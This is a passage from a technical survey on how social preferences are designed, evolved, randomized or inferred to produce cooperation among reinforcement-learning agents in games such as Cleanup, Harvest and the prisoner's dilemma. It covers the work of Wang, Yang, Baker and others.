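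## The case for evolving the preference

The hand-written preferences in the previous section had to fit their task. Guilt helped in Cleanup and did little in Harvest, while envy did the reverse. A look-ahead term helped agents that saw the whole map and ruined cooperation among agents that saw only part of it. Researchers learned which version worked each time by training agents and checking the results. If finding the right preference takes trial and error, a program could run the trials, and run many more of them than people can.

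Wang and colleagues argue for search because designers can't always anticipate the best balance between individual and group reward in a new environment. They base this conclusion on their finding that Cleanup and Harvest needed different preferences. A designer who sets the balance by hand needs some idea of what the solution looks like. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) notes that researchers often choose intrinsic rewards using prior knowledge of how to get an agent to solve a specific task. In Cleanup, it is obvious that some agent has to clean the river, but the designer may have no such knowledge of a less familiar environment.

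The other half of the argument is the record of search elsewhere in machine learning. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) applies the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" to rewards. The lesson is that building human ideas about thinking into a program doesn't work well in the long run. One of Mathewson's examples is Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. Its designers rewarded progress around the track, but found that an agent behind a fast opponent would just follow it, so they added a reward for overtaking. Mathewson still expects people to keep supplying rewards, since people judge whether the resulting behaviour is good, and he thinks evolving rewards could take a long time.

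A year later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) set a stronger precedent in *disco rl*. They used a search to find a learning rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its policy. A neural network represented the rule, and the search adjusted the network to improve the performance of a large population of agents playing 57 Atari games. The resulting rule matched or beat the best expert-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search, and it improved as they added more environments. But the search took each game's reward as given, and when several agents have conflicting interests, someone has to decide whose success counts before a search can begin.

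### Reward as the product of a search

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) supplied the theory behind this approach. Singh and his colleagues start from animals, which evolved to find pleasure in what helped their ancestors reproduce. An artificial agent's reward can come from a similar process. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life, and the best reward is the one that leads the agent to learn the highest-scoring behaviour.

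In a longer follow-up, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\bigl[F(h)\bigr].$$

$R_A$ is the set of candidate rewards for an agent $A$. With each candidate, the agent lives and learns in an environment $E$ drawn from a distribution $P$, producing a history $h$ that is scored by a fitness function $F(h)$. The optimal reward $r_A^{*}$ has the highest average fitness over environments and lifetimes. The agent's learning within a lifetime is the inner loop, and the search for the best reward is the outer loop.

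The optimal reward produces at least as much fitness as rewarding the agent for fitness directly, because fitness is itself one of the candidate rewards. It can produce more because the agent has limited learning ability and a limited lifetime. An agent that could work out the fittest behaviour at once would gain nothing from a different reward.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the gain in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent isn't hungry adds 1 to its fitness, while drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. They tested 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the penalty for thirst was 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based reward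 included some penalty for thirst. But the useful range was narrow, and some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent rarely ate.

In another experiment, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box mildly attractive even when the agent got no food from it. Agents with this reward learned to find and open boxes during the first half, so they could eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with a food-based reward had to start learning then.

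Drinking in the first experiment resembles cleaning in Cleanup, since neither earns anything and both make eating possible. The brute-force search found the value of drinking without a person writing it in, but people chose the fitness function, the features the reward could depend on and the grid of values to test. For the boxes, Singh and colleagues picked those values after some experience with the environment.

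The comparison with Cleanup is also limited. The agent that drinks is the one that later eats, so drinking raises its own fitness. But when an agent cleans the river, others may eat the apples that grow, so a search that scores each agent on its own apples may discard the rewards that lead to cleaning.

### Why individual fitness selects selfish rewards

For example, in a public goods game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1. Each contribution produces a benefit of 3, which all five share equally, whether or not they contributed. A contributor therefore gets back 0.6 from its own contribution, a net loss of 0.4, while the group has a net gain of 2.

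| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

Each agent now has a social preference that adds $w$ times the other players' total payoff to its own. Contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the other four players' total payoff by 2.4, so in the inner loop the agent learns to contribute when $2.4w > 0.4$, or $w > 1/6$.

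Suppose the outer loop tries to evolve $w$, scores each agent by its own payoff and mixes the agents at random. If a fraction $p$ of the population contributes, a contributor expects $2.4p - 0.4$ and a free-rider expects $2.4p$. The contributor is 0.4 behind whatever $p$ is. Agents with weights above 1/6 leave fewer copies in every generation, until only those that free-ride remain. They then earn 0 each, although a population of contributors would earn 2 each. (Evolution has no reason to push $w$ all the way to zero, because every weight below 1/6 leads to the same behaviour.)

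The conclusion doesn't depend on these numbers. *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* describes the general game, in which $n$ players share contributions multiplied by a factor smaller than $n$, and free-riders take over any well-mixed population.

If the outer loop scores whole groups instead, each additional contributor raises a group's score, because a group with $k$ contributors earns $2k$ in total. Copying preferences from the highest-scoring groups will then spread weights above 1/6.

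Biologists use the term multi-level selection for competition that happens within groups and between groups at the same time. The two levels can favor opposite behaviors. For example, one group of five might have four contributors and another only one. Within each group, free-riders earn 1 more than contributors. Across both groups, however, contributors average 1.04 and free-riders 0.96, because most contributors are in the richer group. If agents reproduce according to payoff, the contributors' share grows in the whole population but shrinks within each group. They keep their overall advantage only if something continues to group contributors together.

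The sorting need not be perfect. Suppose each co-player is of the agent's own type with probability $q$ and is otherwise drawn from the whole population. A contributor then meets, on average, $4q$ more contributors than a free-rider does. Each one adds 0.6 to its reward, so it does better than a free-rider when this gain exceeds the 0.4 it loses by contributing, that is, when $2.4q > 0.4$, or $q > 1/6$. This is the same as the threshold for $w$, which is how much an agent must care about others before it contributes.

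People respond to competition between groups too. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) removed the lowest-earning groups from a laboratory game, and contributions rose to very high levels. But participants knew their group could be removed and could act on that knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about how preferences evolve.

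Selection within groups doesn't always destroy cooperation either. The calculation above covers only agents that contribute regardless of what others do. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016), simulated agents could base their contributions on what others gave. Cooperation lasted even under strong selection within groups, and free-riders couldn't exploit the strategy that came to dominate.

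### An evolved reward network

Wang and colleagues tried both remedies, sorting agents and scoring groups, in Cleanup and Harvest. In place of a single weight $w$, they evolved a small neural network that computes the intrinsic reward of agent $i$:

$$u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{2} v_k \,\max\Bigl(0,\; b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{5} W_{jk}\, f_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The network has five inputs, $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$, one for each player, with the agent's own always first. It has two hidden units. Unit $k$ takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant $b_k$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The intrinsic reward is the sum of the two units' outputs, weighted by $v_1$ and $v_2$. Evolution sets all 14 parameters: the ten input weights $W_{jk}$ (together, $\mathbf{W}$), the two constants, and the two output weights (together, $\mathbf{v}$).

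Even a network this small can express simplified versions of several hand-written formulas, so the space that evolution searched already contained them. If one unit computes how far the agent is behind the average of the others, the other computes how far it is ahead, and both entries of $\mathbf{v}$ are negative, the result is inequity aversion measured against the group average. If one unit adds up the others' rewards and its entry in $\mathbf{v}$ is positive, the result is the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues note that $\mathbf{v}$ plays roughly the same role as the envy and guilt weights, which Hughes and colleagues had found by grid search.

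They compared two kinds of input to the reward network. The retrospective version uses a fading record of past rewards, like the one Hughes and colleagues used. The record keeps 97.5% of its value at each step, so half of an apple's contribution is gone after about 27 steps. The prospective version uses the estimates of future extrinsic reward that all five players already make for themselves as part of ordinary learning. An agent cleaning the river would have a low record of past reward but might have a high estimate of future reward.

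Training ran as follows:

1. The program keeps a population of 50 agents. For each episode it draws five of them to play 1,000 steps, and 500 such episodes run in parallel.
2. At every step, each player's reward network turns the five inputs into an intrinsic reward, and its policy network learns from the total reward.
3. After each episode, the program updates a fitness score that counts extrinsic reward only: apples eaten, minus the cost of firing the beam and of being hit. A new episode changes the score by a thousandth of the difference between the episode's return and the old score, so the score averages over roughly the last thousand episodes.
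4. Once a network has had enough experience, evolution can act on it. Fitter networks replace less fit ones, and mutation shifts the numbers in a reward network by up to 0.1. The learning rate and a setting that controls exploration evolve too.

The program copies trained weights from earlier policies to later ones, so the later policies inherit what the earlier ones learned. Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, unlike genetic inheritance in animals, which doesn't pass on what they learn.

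The slow-moving fitness score matters because an agent's return in one episode depends heavily on which four co-players it was matched with. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas (2024)*, a later study that also combined evolution with learning agents, warns that chance effects like these can overpower selection.

### Three arrangements and their results

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of assigning reward networks to players.

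With individual reward networks and random matching of co-players, evolution scores each agent's network by that agent's own return. This is the arrangement that fails in the public goods game.

With individual networks and matching by cooperativeness, the program ranks agents by how cooperative they have been and groups neighbours in the ranking, so that agents play with others about as cooperative as themselves. In Cleanup, the measure of cooperativeness was the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the group's average. Wang and colleagues compare this to a greenbeard, the biologists' term for a visible trait that lets altruists recognise one another. The measure is also designed by hand, since someone had to know that cleaning is the cooperative act in Cleanup. The Harvest measure can't distinguish an agent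 that holds back from one that is bad at finding apples.

When the reward network is shared, all five players in an episode use the same one but have different policies. The program matches the players at random. Policies and reward networks evolve in separate populations. A policy's fitness is its own agent's return, while a reward network's fitness is the total return of the five players who used it. Because each reward network is used with many different policies, it can't succeed by suiting only one of them.

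These are the results with the retrospective input, measured by total reward per episode:

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | About 0 | About 400 |
| Individual | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Equally high | Equally high |

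The 400 in Harvest is what the group gets when everyone collects apples as fast as possible.

Individual networks with random matching did not improve results in Cleanup, as the public goods calculation predicts. The small gain in Harvest is less obvious, but it may arise because fitness counts a whole episode while the learner discounts the future, so even selection for an agent's own return can favour some patience. Matching by cooperativeness had no effect without reward networks, so the agents also needed an intrinsic reward that evolution could shape.

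The shared network solved both games without any measure of who was cooperating. Wang and colleagues conclude that having the same evolved intrinsic reward was sufficient. But this arrangement combines two changes, because the players share a network and evolution scores that network on the group's return. In the public goods game, either change alone would favour generosity. If players had separate networks and evolution scored each on the group total, a generous network would score 2 more than a selfish one. The difference would also be 2 if players shared a network and evolution scored it on the return of one player picked at random. With both changes, the difference is 10. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for either change alone, so their experiments don't show which one was responsible or whether Cleanup needs both.

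With a shared reward network, the forward-looking input still beat having no reward network, but returns were lower and less stable than with the backward-looking input. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward network being of little use until agents have learned to estimate their future rewards well, whereas past rewards are informative from the start. They report that the forward-looking input performed very well when the learning process could adjust each agent's estimates to suit the others' rewards, but they didn't pursue this because the agents would no longer be learning separately.

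In Harvest, agents with shared networks and the backward-looking input earned very equal returns and fined one another less than agents with individual networks or the forward-looking input. Fines had cancelled much of the benefit of the hand-written envy used by Hughes and colleagues. In Cleanup, returns were less equal even when the total was high, as one might expect when some agents have to clean while others eat.

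### Parity with the hand-written preference

Evolution's best result came from the shared network, which reached about the same total reward in both games as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. Wang and colleagues claim only that the two are comparable.

The comparison is fairly loose. Wang and colleagues took the earlier score from the published paper and used a different learning algorithm, and evolution tuned the learning rate as well as the preference. The error bands on their graphs show only how much agents within a population differed, so they don't measure how much the result would change if evolution were rerun.

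A tie still supports the case somewhat, because the outer loop matched the economists' formula without starting from it. But it needed a population of 50 agents and 500 parallel games, and the networks that Wang and colleagues examined came from 150 million steps of training. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of searching for parts of a learning algorithm on experience, training time and interpretability as well as performance. A formula with two weights is hard to beat on experience and training time if it happens to fit the task.

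### Different preferences for different games

The evolved values of $\mathbf{v}$ differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of its two entries was close to zero, so in effect a single unit produced the intrinsic reward. In Harvest, both entries were large and had opposite signs. The weights in $\mathbf{W}$ were positive in both games but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues explain that with random matching, a given position in the input belongs to a different co-player every time, so there is little advantage in weighting one position more than another.

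They interpret the Cleanup network as a simple preference in which agents find it rewarding when others get rewards. The algebra supports this, because a single unit with positive weights can only add up the players' rewards. Comparing the agent's own reward with everyone else's would take weights of opposite sign. The evolved preference in Cleanup is therefore closer to the weighted sum than to guilt, although guilt was the hand-written preference that worked there. The evolved preference and guilt are quite different but led to similar returns, so a high score in Cleanup isn't enough to identify the preference behind it.

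For Harvest, Wang and colleagues suggest only that agents may have needed a more complex reward to keep others from over-harvesting. One natural reading of the two units with opposite signs is that the positive unit responds to any recent eating and the negative one only to a lot of it. The intrinsic reward would then rise as the group eats and fall once the group eats too fast, which would discourage stripping the orchard. This would be a preference about the group's rate of consumption, which none of the formulas in the previous section expresses. The opposite signs could equally mean that the network compares players' rewards, and nobody has published the tests that would distinguish these readings.

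This is the best evidence for the claim that designers can't foresee the right preference. It comes from two games, and Wang and colleagues evolved a separate network for each.

They give two reasons why evolved preferences help. First, the outer loop turns the group's long-run result into an immediate reward, which makes credit assignment easier. Second, the reward networks give agents signals about one another, such as who has been eating, on which they can base cooperation. They also compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm that spreads because the groups holding it do well, regardless of how particular individuals do.

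### What followed the 2019 experiment

Wang and colleagues presented this work in May 2019, and most researchers working on the same games have since continued to write preferences by hand. McKee and colleagues used social value orientations in 2020, and Wei and colleagues later combined altruism and fairness in one formula. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, from 2026, again varies the level of altruism by hand in Cleanup. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* mentions that Bowen Baker gave agents random and uncertain social preferences in 2020, an alternative to both hand-design and evolution that also led to cooperation in Cleanup. Du and colleagues list evolved motivations in their 2023 review as one of several ways to modify rewards.

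Wang and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their own work, which was that their agents had perfect knowledge of everyone's rewards. They proposed replacing this knowledge with a noisier, more local signal, comparable to a smile or a frown. The later self-referenced method of Mohamed and colleagues removes the need to see others' rewards, but it feeds its estimates into hand-written preferences. Nothing in the method rules out feeding the same estimates into an evolved network instead.

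Reward search has advanced faster in single-agent tasks, where designers don't have to choose whose fitness to optimize. *R²E* (2026), for example, evolves reward functions for simulated robots, and other recent systems use language models to propose candidate reward functions.

### Rewards weighted by genetic similarity

Evolutionary biology offers another way to obtain generous rewards. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread by natural selection even when helping lowers the animal's own chances of reproducing. Biologists call the success of an animal's genes, counted across itself and its relatives, inclusive fitness. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) bases a reward on this idea.

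Each agent gets a genotype, a list of $n$ genes. The similarity $h$ of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match, and an agent's inclusive reward adds the others' rewards weighted by similarity:

$$r_i^{*} = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\, r_j .$$

This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with $h$ in place of $w$. Agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so each gives the other's reward a weight of 3/4. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does when the weight exceeds 2/3, so these two would cooperate. Agents that matched at only half their positions would not settle on mutual cooperation.

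In a simpler dilemma, where cooperating reduces the agent's own payoff by $c$ and increases the other player's by $b$, the inclusive reward favours cooperation when $hb > c$. This is Hamilton's rule from biology, with $h$ in place of relatedness. The same rule gives the public goods thresholds of 1/6, because cooperating there reduces the agent's own payoff by 0.4 and benefits others by 2.4.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward in two experiments. In the first, 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes, all played one another. Agents could recognise each opponent but couldn't see its genotype, so they had to learn a separate response to each one. They learned to cooperate with opponents for which $h$ exceeded $c/b$, as the rule predicts. If $b$ is twice $c$, for example, an agent should cooperate with the 21 others that share at least four of its six genes.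 Without the inclusive reward, the agents always defected.

In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. The network had eight communities of eight agents each. All members of a community had the same genotype, and agents had nine neighbours on average. Agents cooperated more when their links stayed mostly inside the community, because higher average similarity lowers the ratio of $b$ to $c$ at which cooperating pays. By a rough calculation, if five of an agent's nine neighbours are from its own community, average similarity is about 0.75 and $b$ has to be about 1.3 times $c$. If links ignore communities, only about one neighbour in nine is from the agent's own, average similarity falls to about 0.49, and $b$ has to be about twice $c$.

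Rosseau and colleagues assigned the genotypes, chose the measure of similarity and wrote the formula that turns similarity into reward. No agent reproduced, mutated or died out during the experiments, and the agents changed only through ordinary learning in the inner loop. The condition $hb > c$ follows from the inclusive reward in two lines of algebra, so the match with Hamilton's rule mainly shows that the agents learned to maximise the reward they received. It doesn't show that evolution would produce such a reward.

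There is some reason to doubt that it would. Two random lists of two-valued genes match at half their positions on average, so the formula makes agents fairly generous to typical strangers. In the usual modern form of Hamilton's rule, relatedness means similarity beyond what chance would produce, so a typical stranger has a relatedness of zero. In a well-mixed population, agents that were generous to strangers would be at the same disadvantage as the contributors in the public goods game.

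Rosseau and colleagues plan to add selection in a further experiment, which they haven't yet run. They want to use Neural MMO, an open-ended game in which agents gather food and water and can fight, and to let the agents reproduce with occasional mutations. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, an earlier paper on the project, reported the same two kinds of network game and also left the open-ended world to future work. In that world, an agent could be on good terms with two others that are enemies of each other, because it might share 60% of its genes with each of them while they share only 20% with each other. Mutation and survival would determine which genotypes exist, and so how much weight agents give one another. The rule that converts shared genes into reward would still be hand-written, and Rosseau and colleagues have three versions of it ready to try.

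## Methods that divide the work between designer and search

Rosseau and colleagues have planned an experiment that would split the work between people and evolution. Other researchers have already built methods that combine design and search, each dividing the four choices from the first section differently.

In one method, agents learn to reward each other for useful behaviour. In another, the designer sets a range of preferences, and each training episode uses new ones drawn from that range. A program can also infer preferences from how agents act. A language model can write reward functions as code, and training agents on them shows which ones work.

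| | Information | Form | Weights | Judging objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments between agents | Designer: what the payer sees and what co-players do | Designer caps the payments; a neural network learns the rest | Learning, while the agents play | Designer: the payer's own extrinsic return, minus a cost for paying |
| Random preferences | Designer: all players' rewards | Designer: a weighted sum | Random draws from a range the designer sets | None for the preferences; the researcher judges the resulting behaviour |
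| Inferred preferences | Designer: all players' rewards, which the program also has to infer | Designer: a weighted sum | Statistical inference from behaviour | Designer: fit to the observed behaviour |
| Reward programs | Designer lists the available game data; the language model picks from it | Language model | Language model; the designer fixes the overall scale | Designer: the team's score on the task |

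### Agents that learn to pay each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave each agent a second neural network alongside its policy. This network, the incentive function, takes in what the agent sees and what its co-players are doing, and outputs a reward for each co-player. The agent stays selfish and learns to give these rewards because they change the recipients' behaviour in ways that benefit it, so they are not a social preference in the sense used so far.

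In Yang and colleagues' method, an agent that gives rewards to another agent calculates how those rewards affect the recipient's learning. It would be simpler to add a "give reward" action and leave the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning, but ordinary learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later.

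Let $\eta^i$ be the weights of payer $i$'s incentive function and $\theta^j$ the weights of recipient $j$'s policy. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agents play an episode. At each step, the recipient's reward is its extrinsic reward plus all the payments it receives: $r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \ne j} r^j_{\eta^i}$.
2. The recipient updates its policy in the ordinary way, with learning rate $\beta$:

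$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\; G^j_t(\eta).$$

Here $\pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)$ is the probability of agent $j$'s action given its observation, and $G^j_t$ is the discounted reward that followed, including incentives. The higher $G^j_t$ is, the more the update favours that action, so an incentive for cleaning makes cleaning more likely.

3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies. The payer adjusts $\eta^i$ to increase its own extrinsic return $J^i$ in this new episode, minus $\alpha$ times the total it paid out in the first one.

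For the third step, the payer needs to know how $J^i$ depends on $\eta^i$. The payments affect its return only by changing the recipients' policies, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \bigl(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\bigr)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i .$$

The first factor is how a small change in the payments affects the recipient's update. It can be calculated because the formula for $\hat\theta^j$ contains the payments. The second factor is how the recipient's new policy affects the payer's return.

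In Yang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the payer offers $\eta_C$ for cooperation and $\eta_D$ for defection, each update changes the recipient's probability of cooperating in proportion to $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$. Since the payer always benefits when the recipient cooperates, its own updates keep raising $\eta_C$ and lowering $\eta_D$. Once $\eta_C - \eta_D$ exceeds 1, the recipient learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues prove that two agents of this kind converge to mutual cooperation. The proof leaves out the cost of paying, as does their experiment on this game, which sets $\alpha$ to zero. A payment of slightly more than 1 for a benefit of 2 would still be worthwhile,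 so the result might survive if payers bore the full cost, but they didn't show this.

They also tested the method in Escape Room, the lever game described earlier. With two agents, one has to pull the lever for the other to leave, and the best possible total reward is 9. With three agents and two needed at the lever, it is 8. Over 20 runs, agents using the method came close to both totals. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and agents with a "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs.

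In Cleanup, pairs of agents that could reward each other collected far more reward than ordinary learners or guilty agents, and nearly as much as a pair trained centrally to maximise joint reward. One agent cleaned, while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. For much of training, the apple-eater gave more for cleaning-beam shots that removed waste than for shots that missed, although nobody had built in this distinction. Late in training it began rewarding misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing and the distinction no longer mattered.

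This version of Cleanup was easier than the original, with two agents instead of five, small maps that each agent could see in full, episodes of 50 steps instead of 1,000, and no fining beam. *D3C* (2020) reports that an ordinary selfish learning algorithm did well in the same version, contrary to what Yang and colleagues found, so the game may be a weak test of methods for producing cooperation.

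*D3C* also objects that each agent that rewards others needs access to every other agent's policy, incentive function and return. Yang and colleagues partly answer this with a decentralised version, in which the rewarding agent estimates a co-player's policy from its behaviour and simulates how the co-player learns. This version also solved the two- and three-agent Escape Rooms, but more slowly. The rewarding agent still has to know what its co-players observe and what rewards they get.

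The designer sets two important numbers. The first is the maximum payment, which Yang and colleagues chose so that it could outweigh any reward an agent loses by cooperating. The designer must therefore know in advance how large that loss can be. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) criticises payment methods in general for depending on such knowledge. The second number is $\alpha$, the amount subtracted from the payer's objective for each point paid. If $\alpha$ is too high, payments shrink to zero before they can change anyone's behaviour. In Cleanup it was 0.0001, so a payment worth 2 points to the cleaner reduced the payer's objective by only 0.0002.

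The most serious problem is that a selfish payer can exploit the agent it pays. When Yang and colleagues matched a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the payer defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Before payments, this outcome gives the payer 0 and its partner −3. In an Escape Room where only one agent could leave, the agent at the lever averaged a negative reward even after payments. The payer had to cover the penalty for pulling the lever only at the start, because smaller payments were enough once its partner had learned to pull it and was exploring less.

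The pair still does better in total than two ordinary learners would. Their combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is −3, compared with −4 for mutual defection, and when both agents can pay, both cooperate. Yang and colleagues suggest that smarter recipients might refuse some payments, but refusing a payment that is too small doesn't increase it. They leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function. The method makes cooperation profitable for the payer, but it has no term for whether the recipient is treated fairly.

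### Drawing preferences at random

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) argues against training agents that always cooperate, because an agent trained only among cooperators has never met a defector and nobody can predict how it will treat one. He wanted agents that would cooperate with cooperators and stop cooperating with defectors. Rather than write a reward for this behavior, he varied the agents' social preferences during training.

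At the start of each episode, the program divides the agents into random groups, some of which may contain a single agent. Within a group, each agent $i$ gets a random weight between 0 and 1 for its own reward and for each other member's. The program scales the weights to add up to 1, and the agent learns from

$$\sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j ,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$'s reward. If it draws 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for its partner, the scaled weights are 2/3 and 1/3. An agent in a group of its own is selfish.

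Each agent $k$ observes only a noisy version of these weights, $\tilde T^k_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(T_{ij}, \Sigma^k_{ij})$. The program draws the noise level $\Sigma^k_{ij}$ separately for each agent and each relationship, so when two agents share rewards, one may observe this accurately while the other gets a much noisier observation.

An agent that can't see its partner's weights clearly has to judge from the partner's past behaviour whether it is likely to cooperate. Baker's prisoner's dilemma gives rewards of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 4 to a lone defector and −2 to its victim. In a single round, an agent does better by cooperating when its weight on the other's reward is more than half its weight on its own. Two agents are in the same group in half the episodes, and the random weights satisfy this condition in three quarters of those, so an agent has a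 direct reason to cooperate in 3 of 8 episodes.

After training, Baker removed the social preferences and the noise, so each agent played the original game for its own reward. Two copies of the trained agent cooperated. The agent defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without random preferences ended up always defecting. The tested agent was therefore using a strategy it had learned with social preferences, although its objective no longer included them. Reciprocity can also benefit a selfish agent, because the game lasts many rounds and an agent that defects against a reciprocator loses later rewards.

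The reciprocity depended on agents having different information. When both agents saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect. When their observations differed but their noise levels were equal, they learned to cooperate, though they often kept cooperating with an agent that always defected. Baker also found it important to replace 10% of the agents during training with earlier versions of themselves, which gave the agents more varied partners.

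When three agents took turns playing in pairs, those trained with noise usually matched a stranger's behaviour at their first meeting, after watching it play others. Agents trained without noise never learned to do this. Even the agents trained with noise remembered longer histories less well. After building rapport with one partner, they tended to prefer that partner to a known defector, but far from reliably.

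The method also worked in Cleanup and Harvest without modification, with returns that Baker describes as comparable to earlier results. The noise made no difference in either game, and random weights were enough. These results therefore support varying preferences, but not the explanation based on uncertainty.

One objection is that the designer has replaced one hand-written preference with a hand-written distribution of preferences. Baker calls his choices "rather arbitrary", but at least one affected the results. In a game where agents earn rewards by pairing off, pairs were more stable when agents were divided into groups during training than when everyone had a random weight for everyone else. Baker replies that the choices needed little tuning and that he used the same ones in every game. Inequity aversion, by contrast, needed guilt in one game and envy in another.

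Baker has a weaker answer to the designer's loss of control over what agents learn. In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. Two of the trained agents often learned to gang up and keep the third away from the food, and in some settings a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Scarcity partly explains this, and the group had fewer deaths in total than selfish agents did, though the selfish agents' deaths were more evenly spread. But a designer who considers this outcome unacceptable has no reward term to remove that would prevent it. Training also required many episodes, about 3.8 million per 1,000 training iterations, and Baker says the method is no "silver bullet".

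### Inferring altruism from behaviour

A designer who wants an agent to care about others as people do could try to measure that concern in people. Mehta and Shah tried this with happiness ratings and got a very uncertain estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for rewards that would explain observed actions.

In the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, agent $i$ in a group of $n$ agents acts on

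$$U_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i} .$$

Here $r_i$ represents the agent's own goals, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the same quantity over the other group members. Villin and Dimitrakakis call $r_i$ an intrinsic reward, but it corresponds to what earlier sections call extrinsic reward, the part that doesn't depend on how others fare. The altruism level $\lambda_i$ is zero for a selfish agent, positive for one that values others' success and negative for one that dislikes it.

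Observing one group is often not enough to tell $r_i$ and $\lambda_i$ apart. Suppose a chef acts as if passing a plate to a colleague were worth 0.6. The chef might simply like passing plates, or might put a weight of 0.6 on the colleague's gain of 1. With a colleague who gains only 0.5 from the plate, the value would stay at 0.6 if the chef likes passing plates, but drop to 0.3 if the motive is altruism. In practice, the colleagues' goals are unknown too, so the program has to infer everyone's goals and altruism together.

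Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if there are $n+1$ agents and each appears in two groups, the agents' behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every agent's own goals up to a constant. The groups must differ enough in how their members behave; formally, this is a condition on the rank of a matrix. The result also requires that agents are in a particular kind of equilibrium, in which each chooses better actions more often than worse ones, given what the others do.

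Real behaviour rarely meets that assumption exactly, so the practical method drops it. The program first estimates which policies could have produced the observed actions. It then favours combinations of goals and altruism that would make those policies close to optimal.

They tested this on a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs, each with different goals and each slightly antisocial, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' goals, the program replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose altruism the researchers could set from −8 to 8. All methods received 1,000 recorded episodes. Lower numbers in the table are better. The last column compares the human-role chef's results with those that a partner that knew the true goals would have produced.

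| | Error in altruism | Error in own goals | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, all three pairs observed | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair observed | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method, one pair observed | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With MAMQL, making the artificial partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes hurt, because the partner pursued goals the chef didn't have. Giving someone else's reward a high weight is therefore of little use if the estimate of that reward is wrong.

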